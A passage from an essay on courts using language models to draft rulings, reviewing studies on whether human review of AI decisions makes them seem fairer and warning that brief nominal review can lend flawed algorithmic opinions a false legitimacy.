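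### A human signature reassures people

Courts may assume that people would object if they knew a language model had been used. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand.

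In a follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision. Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer closed the gap.

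According to the abstract of an earlier version, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), the researchers varied whether the human judge made a thorough or only a brief review. Even a brief review closed the gap completely.

In the published study, human review closed the gap fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The earlier version had found a smaller gap among Black participants to begin with. Ferrari and colleagues cite another study in which Black participants rated judges' use of AI as more legitimate and procedurally fair than White and Hispanic participants did. They suggest that people from groups with a history of unfair treatment may see AI as a check on biased judges. If so, adding a human judge would reassure them less.

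Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Suppose the TCU could review each machine opinion thoroughly in three hours or skim it in ten minutes. For 2,000 complaints a year, thorough review would take 6,000 hours and skimming about 333. If the public considers both equally fair, public opinion gives the court no reason to spend the extra 5,667 hours, even if reviewers would catch most wrong opinions by reading thoroughly and hardly any by skimming.

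These experiments measured how fair a procedure seems to people who have no stake in the case. A prisoner might feel differently if a judge had denied his petition after a ten-minute review. Perceived fairness still matters, because people are more willing to obey courts they consider fair. But a court can't use it to determine whether its reviewers are doing their job.

The findings also weaken one argument for secrecy. If people accept AI assistance as long as a human decides, the Los Angeles court may have less to fear from telling litigants about Learned Hand than it seems to think. But much would depend on what the notice said. "A judge reviewed this AI-assisted ruling" would reassure most readers whether the judge had spent an hour on it or a minute. A notice that included the model's original conclusion and the judge's changes would let the losing side check how the two differed.
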